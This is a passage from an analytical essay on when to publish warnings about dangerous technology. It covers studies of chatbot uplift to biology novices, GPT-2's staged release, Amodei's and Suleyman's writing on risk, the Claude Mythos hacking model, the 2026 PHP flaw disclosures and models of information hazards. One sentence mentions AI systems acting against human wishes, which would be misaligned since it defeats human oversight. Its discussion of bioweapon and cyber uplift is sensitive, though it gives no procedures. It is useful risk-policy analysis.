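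"Attention hazard" is the right term, since the public could already use most of these models. Attackers probably learned little from the study. Hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots every week, and someone who wants help hardly needs a scientific paper to think of asking one. AI companies had also said in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The case for publishing is therefore stronger than it may first seem under the rule proposed by Lewis and colleagues, which is stricter when the possible attackers are many and unsophisticated, as novices are. The study also gave officials a number where they previously had only a general worry.

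The weakest part of the impact statement is its claim that people with limited training can perform "at or above expert levels". This is true of some of the tests, but a reader could take it to mean that a beginner with a chatbot can do an expert's job. The team did describe how their results apply to physical laboratories as "an urgent open question".

### The same question in a laboratory

A trial published in February 2026 partly answered it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, working alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use AI as well as the internet.

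Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models' safety classifiers were turned off, so refusals probably don't explain the result. AI seemed to help a little, because people who had it tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

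Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Anyone who has only read about AI, including a would-be attacker, may overrate it in the same way.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions and handling cells are different skills and a chatbot can help much more with the first. But a newspaper that reported only the first study would make the danger look greater than one that reported both. Publishing a disappointing result is therefore useful, and it may even discourage someone who expected a chatbot to do the work. Neither study shows what the latest models can do, however. Active Site ran the laboratory trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls the trial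 a snapshot of AI in mid-2025. The computer study used models from the same period, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

### Tests that nobody can run or print

Neither team asked anyone to make a weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains why evidence on whether AI helps people develop weapons is so scarce. Researchers who run realistic tests or publish the results could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The results might also be information hazards. So researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly on what other states are doing with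 AI.

It is hard to tell whether the substitutes overstate or understate the risk. The people in the laboratory trial had equipment and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed, which makes the test too easy. But they worked alone for only eight weeks, while a determined group might have years and a trained biologist. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people with some expertise, and these two studies tested only novices.

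The public may not see the results of a test even after someone has run it. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators vary in how much detail they report and that some withhold their results entirely because they consider them too sensitive. Yet companies base important decisions on such evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to a new model after tests raised the possibility that it could help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Outsiders often couldn't see enough of the evidence to judge whether the companies' concern was justified.

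This secrecy may protect the public. An attacker who read a full account of a realistic test would learn which parts of the work AI makes easier and which parts people still fail at. The participants' conversations with the models might also contain dangerous advice, and publishing them would create the kind of data hazard that Urbina's and Zhang's teams both tried to avoid.

The other reading is that under secrecy the public has to trust claims it can't check, often from companies testing their own products. A company might understate a danger to sell a model, or exaggerate it to make the model look powerful. Honest mistakes can also go uncorrected for longer when the evidence is secret, as one did in the botulinum case. The harm can be far greater when governments act on such claims, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not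 to exist.

Both readings are partly right, because they apply to different parts of a test. Secrecy is easy to justify for the most sensitive questions and the conversations with the models, but much harder for the number of participants, what the researchers compared them with and how large the difference was. Both 2026 studies published all three. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure before the results were in, so readers can check that they didn't choose a convenient one afterwards.

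Readers can't tell from such numbers how closely a secret test resembles the work of making a weapon. Vetted reviewers could judge that in confidence, as the journal's reviewers did when they saw what Urbina's team had withheld. But they can't assess a test that nobody has run. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, and that laws and treaties make it hard to study whether toxins designed by AI would work. Ouagrham-Gormley's question about the 40,000 molecules therefore still has no public answer.

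## AI company leaders who write about misuse of their own products

On February 14, 2019, the research laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI said it would keep most of the model private because people might use it to do harm. The company was little known at the time and would not sell a chatbot for years, but many researchers still saw the warning as advertising. People who run AI companies have faced the same suspicion ever since, whether they warn about their products or praise them.

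### Withholding GPT-2

OpenAI named four possible misuses in *Better language models and their implications* (2019): misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It described each in a single line, and also listed benefits such as writing assistants and better translation. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision, and acknowledged that other laboratories could reproduce the work. It mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

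According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular tool for building AI models, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. OpenAI drew more criticism by letting selected journalists try a demonstration version. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to the company hinting at dangers without backing them up.

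OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had caught any extremists doing so.

Five years after the warning, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it was issued, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that all four misuses had happened, but mostly with far better models that came out much later. He thought the most disruptive use so far was churning out low-grade articles for money, which OpenAI had not predicted. OpenAI had imagined what an evil version of itself might do, but few organisations had its skills, and misuse spread only when anyone could use the tools. Clark also accepted part of EFF's complaint. OpenAI had tested how convincing fake news articles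 were, but had done no experiment on impersonation.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because other researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the model and would release it against the company's wishes, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Secrecy could not have lasted long anyway. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by January 2026 a programmer quoted by Willison (2026) could train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73.

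OpenAI has since come close to agreeing with its critics. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the treatment of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. Brundage feared that the company now wanted "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would hold anything back.

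As of 2026, the critics look right about GPT-2 itself, which was too weak to do much damage. The warning about language models in general was accurate but several years early. OpenAI had tied that warning to one product, so when the product proved harmless, many people concluded that the warning was unfounded.

### Suleyman's "pessimism aversion"

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks his colleagues dismiss warnings too readily. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar use "pessimism aversion" for people's tendency, especially among elites, to ignore, play down or reject accounts that seem too negative.

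A few years after founding DeepMind, Suleyman told about a dozen technology founders and executives that AI might invade people's privacy, spread misinformation and destroy jobs. His last slide showed the townspeople from *The Simpsons* marching with clubs and torches. His listeners conceded that there might be risks, said that people had always found solutions, and moved on to the next presentation.

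The other occasion was a university seminar on technological risk, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than twenty years' experience argued that DNA-making equipment was becoming so cheap that someone could soon create a germ far deadlier than any in nature. The professor said that one person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience refused to believe it, saying that there must be controls and that such diseases must be hard to make. Suleyman was shaken but said nothing, and everyone went out for pizza afterwards.

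Suleyman describes convincingly how people, himself included, avoid an unpleasant subject, but the story doesn't show that the audience was wrong. It was sensible to ask how hard such a germ would be to make, because in the 1990s American officials had greatly exaggerated how easy germ weapons were to make. If every doubt is dismissed as pessimism aversion, nobody can challenge a mistaken warning. The better complaint is that nobody seems to have looked for the answers afterward. When David Relman heard about mirror bacteria at a different dinner, he spent months asking specialists whether the danger was real.

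Pessimism aversion also differs from deciding to keep quiet for safety's sake, since a person who does that has already acknowledged the danger. Readers of a cheerful article usually can't tell whether the author left out the dangers because of pessimism aversion, for safety, or to help sell something.

Suleyman says he made his argument "behind closed doors" for a decade before making it in public. He wants governments and companies to be able to restrict powerful technologies and even shut some down. But he also writes that stepping away from them is not an option, a position that suits his interests as someone who builds them. Richard Slaughter similarly criticized Drexler for warning about nanotechnology while treating its arrival as inevitable.

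Other AI executives have been more or less gloomy depending on the occasion. In June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI published a mostly hopeful essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which mentions safety problems in general terms but describes no particular misuse. The next month, at a Federal Reserve conference, he said that an enemy of the United States might use superintelligent AI to design a biological weapon. He must have known of this danger when he wrote the essay, so he chose to leave it out, though not necessarily for cynical reasons.

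### Amodei on the benefits

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later left OpenAI with Clark and others to found Anthropic. He opened *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay about how AI might improve the world, by explaining why he had previously said so little about the benefits.

His first reason was that market forces would deliver many of the benefits whatever he wrote, while the risks depended on what people did about them. He also worried that an AI company praising AI sounds like propaganda, and thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", finance slang for promoting one's own investments. He disliked executives who talked like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought a science-fiction style made readers take the subject less seriously.

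He wrote about the benefits anyway because, he argued, fear can motivate people but they also need hope and something to fight for.

The argument from leverage is a good one, and it applies well beyond AI. A technology usually has plenty of people promoting its benefits, so an author can add more by writing about dangers that would otherwise go unmentioned. But the argument doesn't establish how much to say about those dangers, because the people who could reduce a risk and the people who might exploit it can read the same warning.

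Amodei expected AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments and direct laboratory work, and to speed up the most important discoveries tenfold or more. This is plainly dual use. A reader who believes that anyone will be able to get an expert biologist's help for a few dollars can see without being told that a murderer could get it too. The essay is optimistic, but Amodei said at the start that he would mostly keep talking about risks, so his work as a whole is not one-sided.

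### Amodei on the dangers

Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on January 26, 2026. In it he set himself three principles for discussing risk. The first was to avoid "doomerism", meaning treating catastrophe as inevitable or thinking about it quasi-religiously. He believed sensational voices had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a political backlash. The second was to admit uncertainty, including the possibility that AI will improve more slowly than he expects. The third was to propose rules that do as little collateral damage as possible, and to ask for stronger ones only when the evidence is stronger.

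Amodei considered several dangers, including AI systems that act against human wishes and dictators who use AI to seize power. His argument about terrorism starts from Bill Joy's fear that new technologies would empower extreme individuals. Amodei wrote that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two may rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has years of training, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Amodei feared that AI would give the loner a virologist's ability without the training, and so without the discipline and career that tend to go with it.

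Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 100 million adults want to kill on a huge scale. If one adult in a thousand could make a biological weapon, and people with the motive were as likely as anyone else to have the skill, the expected number with both would be 0.1. If only one in ten thousand people with the motive had the skill, the number would fall to 0.01. An AI tutor that enabled one in ten of the 100 to make the weapon would raise it to 10, even though nobody had become more violent.

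One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei answered that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because only capable people succeed and become known. Studying successful attackers therefore can't show how many less capable people would try if attacks were easier. That is a fair point, but it also means nobody has a good estimate of the number.

Amodei declined to explain how anyone would make a biological weapon, "for reasons that should be obvious". He still had to persuade readers that the danger was real, and did so mostly by describing results and leaving out the methods.

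| Subject | What Amodei includes | What he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Making a weapon | AI might guide a non-biologist through it over weeks or months | The steps, including those that are not widely known |
| Anthropic's tests | By mid-2025, AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling" the chance of success in some areas | The tasks behind the estimate |
| Anthropic's safeguards | A separate program blocks dangerous answers | Which steps it looks for |
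| Other AI companies | Some have no such program | Their names |
| Companies that sell DNA | In one test, 36 of 38 filled an order they should have questioned | Their names |

Naming the AI companies without safeguards would have put pressure on them, but it would also have shown attackers whose products to use. Amodei applied the same reasoning to the law, writing that companies should not have to disclose which steps in making a weapon they are blocking. The people he thanked for comments on drafts included Kevin Esvelt, who has argued for caution about hazardous ideas.

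A few details he included seem unnecessary. In one sentence he describes how future biology might make such attacks attractive to people who would be put off by them today, but the case for safeguards was strong enough without it. He also wrote that mirror life could in the worst case destroy all life on Earth, which goes further than the scientists who raised the alarm did.

### Do the warnings sell the product?

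Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic showed Amodei's second essay to reporters before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the warning along with the news that the company's latest tools were much discussed in Silicon Valley.

The suspicion grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The company gave access only to Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

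Outside experts agreed that the model was a significant advance but disagreed about how alarming it was. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model had managed any of those tasks before April 2025. But the institute had tested it against systems with almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said many of his colleagues had expected such a model.

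Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on sale (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and had played the media, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. Anthropic had said in April that it planned to release such models once it had developed safeguards, so the release was not a reversal. That does not settle whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company had a strong financial reason to think they were.

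Amodei can point to some costs, such as the program that blocks dangerous biological answers, which he says accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He has also supported AI safety laws that apply to Anthropic but exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which answers the charge that he wants rules to crush small competitors. But he also mentions that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold during a year in which it spoke up for regulation, so talking about danger has evidently not frightened investors away.

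Companies can also market a product by saying that it is safe. In 2025 Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's post on safety, which played down its earlier caution over GPT-2, felt like "marketing" and was a way to hype AI. He may have been right both times. But if a company can profit from calling its product either dangerous or safe, readers can't use the profit motive to judge which statement is true. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was justified. Readers can reasonably ask for evidence checked by someone without a stake in the company. Such evidence was available for Mythos but not for most of what OpenAI said about GPT-2.

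### Do the essays give attackers ideas?

Amodei's essay gives an attacker no procedure, so it poses almost no data hazard. The general idea was not new either, since Joy had described it in 2000 and Amodei says his company has been talking about AI and biological weapons since 2023. The remaining risk is an attention hazard. When the head of a leading AI company writes that his product might soon help an ordinary person kill millions, the claim reaches people who would never read a scientific paper, and they have reason to believe him.

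Al-Zawahiri became interested in germ weapons because his enemies kept saying they were simple to make. Amodei is more careful, writing that making one still takes great skill and describing the safeguards an attacker would face. But he also predicts that AI will remove the difficulty, and a would-be attacker might remember only that part. Suleyman's professor took a bigger risk by saying that one person could probably do it already. The professor was speaking to a seminar, and Suleyman repeated the remark to a far larger audience in his book.

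Amodei's observation that mass murderers follow fashions gives this worry some support. He writes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, although no new technology explains the change. If killers choose their methods by imitation, publicizing a method could matter a great deal. The likeliest reply is that they imitate other killers, so an essay about a crime nobody has committed gives them no one to copy. The research on suicide reports fits this reply, since it found a clear effect for reports about celebrities and none for general coverage.

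Silence would also have protected the public less in this case than in most, because so many people already use chatbots. Legislators probably learn the most from the essay, because few of them test what a chatbot will refuse to answer.

### Too mild or too alarming?

Some readers think Amodei's remedies are too small for the dangers he describes. If an attack could kill millions, it seems odd to begin by asking companies to publish information about their safety practices, and odder still to go on building the technology. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2025, calling its policy of learning from gradual releases "reckless experimenting on the public". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay good in many respects, particularly for readers new to the subject,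 but had reservations.

Amodei replies that stopping is impossible. If one company stopped, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and if every democracy stopped, dictatorships would carry on. He also thinks extreme demands without strong evidence produce a backlash, and he says it may soon be time for a law aimed specifically at biological weapons. His point about backlash is plausible, given how GPT-2 damaged the credibility of later warnings. The claim that nobody can stop is harder to accept from someone whose company would lose the most by stopping. Biologists did abandon their plans for mirror bacteria, although they had far less money at stake.

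Other readers think he exaggerates. Amodei recalls that sceptics first said chatbots offered nothing that Google didn't. When that became hard to defend, they said chatbots couldn't help with the whole process of making a weapon. He thinks both objections fail to recognise how fast AI is improving. But the second was stronger than he suggested, since the laboratory trial published a month after his essay gave it some support, at least for models from mid-2025.

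The objection he takes most seriously is that the people AI would help most may not want help with a biological attack. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and would take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He answers that motives can change, that committed terrorists are patient, and that one exception would be enough. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes possible.

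Clark's experience with GPT-2 is a reason to take that last caution seriously. He concluded that people who build AI can often foresee what will go wrong, but are bad at judging when it will happen and how much harm it will do. They also tend to assume that everyone else is as capable and determined as they are. Amodei may also be making this assumption when he imagines a disturbed loner patiently following instructions for months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Several of those remedies, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, would be worth having even if Amodei is wrong about AI.

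## How to weigh a warning, and who should decide

Amodei's critics disagreed about how great the danger was. An author deciding whether to publish a warning must also estimate how much the warning would change the danger. The warning may help both attackers and defenders, so the author has to compare the two effects. Often several people know about the same danger, so it also matters whose estimate decides whether the warning is published.

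### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of a certain kind of attack is 1% a year if nobody publishes a warning. Publication helps attackers, which multiplies the risk by (1 + a). It also prompts better defences, which multiply the risk by (1 − d). The new risk is

1% × (1 + a) × (1 − d).

Suppose a is 0.2, so that attackers' gains alone would raise the risk by a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%. If better defence then removes 10% of that risk (d = 0.1), 1.08% remains and the warning has done harm. If it removes 25%, 0.90% remains and the warning has helped. Publication lowers the risk only when d is greater than a/(1 + a), which is about 17% here.

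The required defence rises steeply as a grows. If a warning doubles the risk from attackers, defenders must remove more than half of the total risk to make up for it, and if it multiplies the risk by ten, they must remove more than 90%. Because a has no upper limit but d can't exceed 100%, warnings about wholly new dangers are the hardest to justify. An idea that no attacker has had yet could multiply a tiny risk many times.

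An author who is unsure about *a* should use its average value, which may be far from the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *a* is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 2. The average is 0.245, so defence has to remove about 20% of the risk. An author who used only the more likely value would think that 5% was enough.

Attackers may also discover the idea themselves, which reduces the harm of publishing it. Suppose that the risk rises from 1% to 1.2% if attackers know the idea, but there is a 75% chance that they will find it without help. If the author stays silent, the risk is 1.15%. Publication raises it only to 1.2%, so a falls from 0.2 to about 0.04, and a defence that removes just over 4% of the risk is enough to justify the warning. The same applies to d, because a warning achieves little if defenders would soon have noticed the danger anyway.

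The model leaves out timing. An attacker can read a warning on the day it appears, while a vaccine or a law may take years, so the risk could rise for a long time before it falls. The model also counts all attacks as equal. A defence that stopped many small attacks but not the largest one could lower the yearly risk while raising the expected number of deaths. The model also omits accidents and the other benefits of openness, such as better science and better-informed voters. Above all, nobody can measure a or d for an event that has never happened. The model is still useful for showing what an author would have to believe for publication to make sense.

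### What attackers know and what defenders can do

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines the size of the two effects. The paper is about AI research and followed the argument over GPT-2, but its questions apply to any field.

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what attackers would know without the publication. Attackers might make the discovery themselves, hear about it from other attackers, or read it when somebody else publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out that last possibility, because if every researcher assumes a rival is about to publish, they all publish and the assumption comes true. They want researchers to choose as they would like the whole field to choose. That is good advice for a journal or a funder setting a rule. It is less convincing for an author who knows that a newspaper will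 print the story tomorrow, since silence would then delay attackers by only a day and leave defenders with less information.

To use a published idea, attackers must also find it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people of moderate ability, who can apply an idea but could not have thought of it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Most of al-Qaeda's recruits in 1999 were below it, because they could not have used a technical paper on germs, and a large state weapons programme might be above it.

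Who a release helps most depends on what it contains. A new scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it. Working code helps beginners more than experts, who could have written it from the description. A fully trained AI model helps people who can't afford to train one. Leaving technical details out of a warning therefore protects mainly against less capable attackers. That is worth doing when there are many of them, but it does little to stop a skilled group that lacked only the idea.

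A warning helps defenders only if they learn something new from it and can act on it. If a technology has one obvious misuse, warning about it is redundant, but if it has many hidden weaknesses, learning of one can be very valuable. For defenders to act, an effective solution must exist, someone must work on it, and people must be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost. Knowledge of the weapon doesn't always help with this. For example, a blueprint for a machine that enriches uranium is useless to someone designing a better bomb shelter.

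Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse is less likely to improve security than publishing software flaws. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which nobody can change quickly. In one early case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in voices they recognise, which engineers can't fix. Programs that detect AI-generated material may help, but attackers can use a freely available detector to find out which of their fakes it misses.

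### Why software differs from biology

The same questions explain why people who study software flaws usually favour disclosure and people who study dangerous germs often don't.

| | Software flaw | Master-keyed locks | New way to make a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws | Some already had | Less often, because a scientific discovery is harder |
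| How soon can defenders fix it? | Often within weeks | Only by replacing the system | Perhaps after years, perhaps never |
| How does the fix spread? | Often by automatic update | One building at a time | Through manufacturing, delivery and public consent |

In 1853 the lockmaker Hobbs argued that rogues already knew more than honest people could teach them, which implies that a is close to zero. If he was right, even a small improvement in defence justified talking openly about locks. His argument has much less bearing on d. When Matt Blaze published the master-key flaw 150 years later, he admitted that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think he quarrelled with the locksmiths partly because he came from computer security, where a fix usually follows disclosure, whereas fixing locks requires somebody to visit every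 door.

Both parts of the argument for openness may fail for a new germ weapon. Few attackers may already know the idea, and scientists may be unable to develop a vaccine, as they have been for HIV despite decades of work. Publication is easier to defend when scientists can develop a treatment in a reasonable time, or when the warning lets officials block access to something an attacker needs.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show that software can be less straightforward too. Attackers might well have found these flaws without help, since several teams had found them independently, including OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Secrecy had also delayed the repair. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's security team worked by consensus and feared that any fix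 would break other people's software. The team didn't yet know that the flaw could let an outsider run code on a server. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, and users couldn't complain about the delay because they didn't know about the flaw.

Information about the flaws then leaked in stages. On October 20 someone posted their reference numbers on the forum Hacker News and claimed that attackers could use the flaws to take over servers (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The security company Calif, which had alerted PHP in August, accidentally published a video of a working attack. Early the next day, according to the PHP Foundation, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard didn't answer Greig's requests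 for comment.

The attacks may not have begun with these leaks. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dated the first attempts to October 17, before the public rumours. Somebody had either found the flaws independently or heard about them privately. The leak helped defenders even though it contained no fix. European and British agencies told organisations to get ready, and the EU's cybersecurity team suggested that those unable to patch immediately consider disconnecting exposed systems. A general warning was enough for these steps. Isolating a population from a virus while scientists worked on a vaccine would be much harder.

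PHP's patches are an exception to Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 claim that software patches "fully resolve the vulnerability". Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched, many because they ran versions that PHP no longer updates. In November, PHP also had to repair an incomplete fix for the October flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). In the model, a perfect patch that reaches half of all systems gives a d of 50%, so disclosure lowers the risk only if it less than doubles the danger from attackers. Disclosure may still have met that condition for PHP, because many people had already found the flaws.

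If a warning leads people to protect themselves and little happens, it also looks much like a false alarm, and people may be less likely to believe the next warning. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

### Is it safe to discuss a general idea?

Many writers try to avoid the problem by discussing dangers openly and leaving out technical details. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, has defended this approach, and Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, has criticised it. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects on long-term risks, summarised both sides in a guide to the subject.

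Much like the simple model, Turchin measures the value of a public statement about a catastrophic risk by how much better preparation raises humanity's chance of survival, minus the added chance that somebody will use the information to cause the catastrophe. He expects the result to favour open discussion of general ideas, because defenders need a complete list of the dangers to set priorities, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. He also suspects that an idea an outsider has after a day's thought is already obvious to specialists. And he argues that it is hard for further discussion to make matters worse, because scientists have already published the genomes of pandemic flu viruses.

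Lewis replies that the general idea can be most of the danger. Thinking of a way to misuse a technology may be harder than working out the steps. If so, even a warning without details reveals the harder part. As in his 2018 paper, he argues that ideas obvious to experts may be new to attackers, because "a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind". The Tylenol poisonings, which Nonlinear's guide mentions, support his argument.

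Lewis is right that a warning can be dangerous even without the details, as the drug designers' experiment with poisons showed. Turchin's claim that things can hardly get worse is the weakest part of his case. Having a genome is only one step towards a weapon, so an attacker might still lack plenty of other information.

His point about priorities is harder to answer. If biologists keep their worst fears secret, the public and most funders can't weigh them against other dangers and may neglect them. Lewis thinks the few people who need specifics, such as officials and particular scientists, can usually hear them in private, while everyone else can manage with a general case for taking biological risks seriously. This works if the author knows who has to act, but not if those people are scattered across several fields or haven't started their careers yet. That was one reason the mirror-life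 group issued its warning publicly.

They also disagree about whether to publish before someone careless does. Turchin notes that if careful people keep quiet, someone less interested in prevention may raise the idea instead. Lewis grants that speaking before a reckless person does has some benefit, but he thinks delay is usually worth more, unless the author knows that disclosure is imminent. A careful author who publishes early to preempt a careless disclosure makes disclosure certain, when it might otherwise not have happened for years.

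Turchin, like Bostrom, warns that suppressing an idea can signal its importance. Nonlinear's guide points out that the evidence for this is biased, because people hear only about the attempts at suppression that failed.

The guide roughly sorts information by how much harm it could do and how many people know it. If information could affect only a few people slightly, an author needn't worry about it. If it could do great harm but many others know it or soon will, controlling materials and equipment is more useful than trying to keep the secret. Secrecy makes sense mainly for information that is both powerful and rare. However, an author can easily overestimate how many people know an idea, because it seems obvious after months of thinking about it.

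### Warnings that speed up rivals

Competitors may also take a developer's warning about its technology as a sign of progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analysed this with a mathematical model of two AI laboratories. One finds proof that its system has a dangerous capability and can either warn the public or keep quiet. A warning leads outsiders to strengthen their defences. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so the other laboratory may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

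Ding was thinking of cases such as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It isn't publicly known whether that announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But laboratories evidently do respond to hints about each other's progress. OpenAI has reported that it started work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

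In Ding's worked example, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are well ahead in their research. A rival finds it worthwhile to speed up if the laboratory giving the warning has at least a 60% chance of being ahead. Laboratories with a lead have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of a lead than it would if leading laboratories warned as often as the others.

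In this example, whether warnings make an accident less likely depends on how much the laboratory gains by giving them. With a moderate reward, 18% of the advanced laboratories and 28% of the others report the dangers they find, and the rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. Overall, the chance of an accident falls by about 0.02 percentage points. With a larger reward, more laboratories report dangers (33% of the advanced ones and 50% of the others), but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by about 0.08 percentage points.

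The numbers are invented, but the reason for the reversal matters. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the extra protection outweighs the danger from a faster race. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk in this case. A subsidy or good publicity removes that assurance, because the laboratory may then gain from a warning that makes an accident more likely. This makes the old suspicion that AI companies warn for attention more precise, because it shows that even a true warning can do harm if a company gives it for publicity.

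Ding's most practical result comes from giving laboratories in the example the option of telling defenders in confidence instead of warning the public. The share of public warnings after which the rival speeds up falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, partly because more laboratories report. But the example assumes that the rival never learns of the confidential reports, and the PHP leaks show how optimistic that is when many organisations have to prepare a defence at once. It also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the leader were out of reach, news of its progress might discourage the rival instead.

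The simple model can include this effect as another multiplier. In the earlier case, publication cut the risk from 1% to 0.90%. If the warning also caused a race that raised that risk by 15%, the result would be 1.035%, slightly higher than if nothing had been published. Journalists and academics can usually ignore this effect, because their warnings reveal nothing about how far their own work has got. For the head of an AI company, it may matter more than any help the warning gives to terrorists.

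### One author deciding for everyone

Even an author who weighs all this carefully may get it wrong, and other people may be making the same decision. Suppose five authors each know of a danger that would be better kept quiet, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. That chance rises to 65% with ten authors and 88% with twenty, even though each author's chance of error is still 10%.

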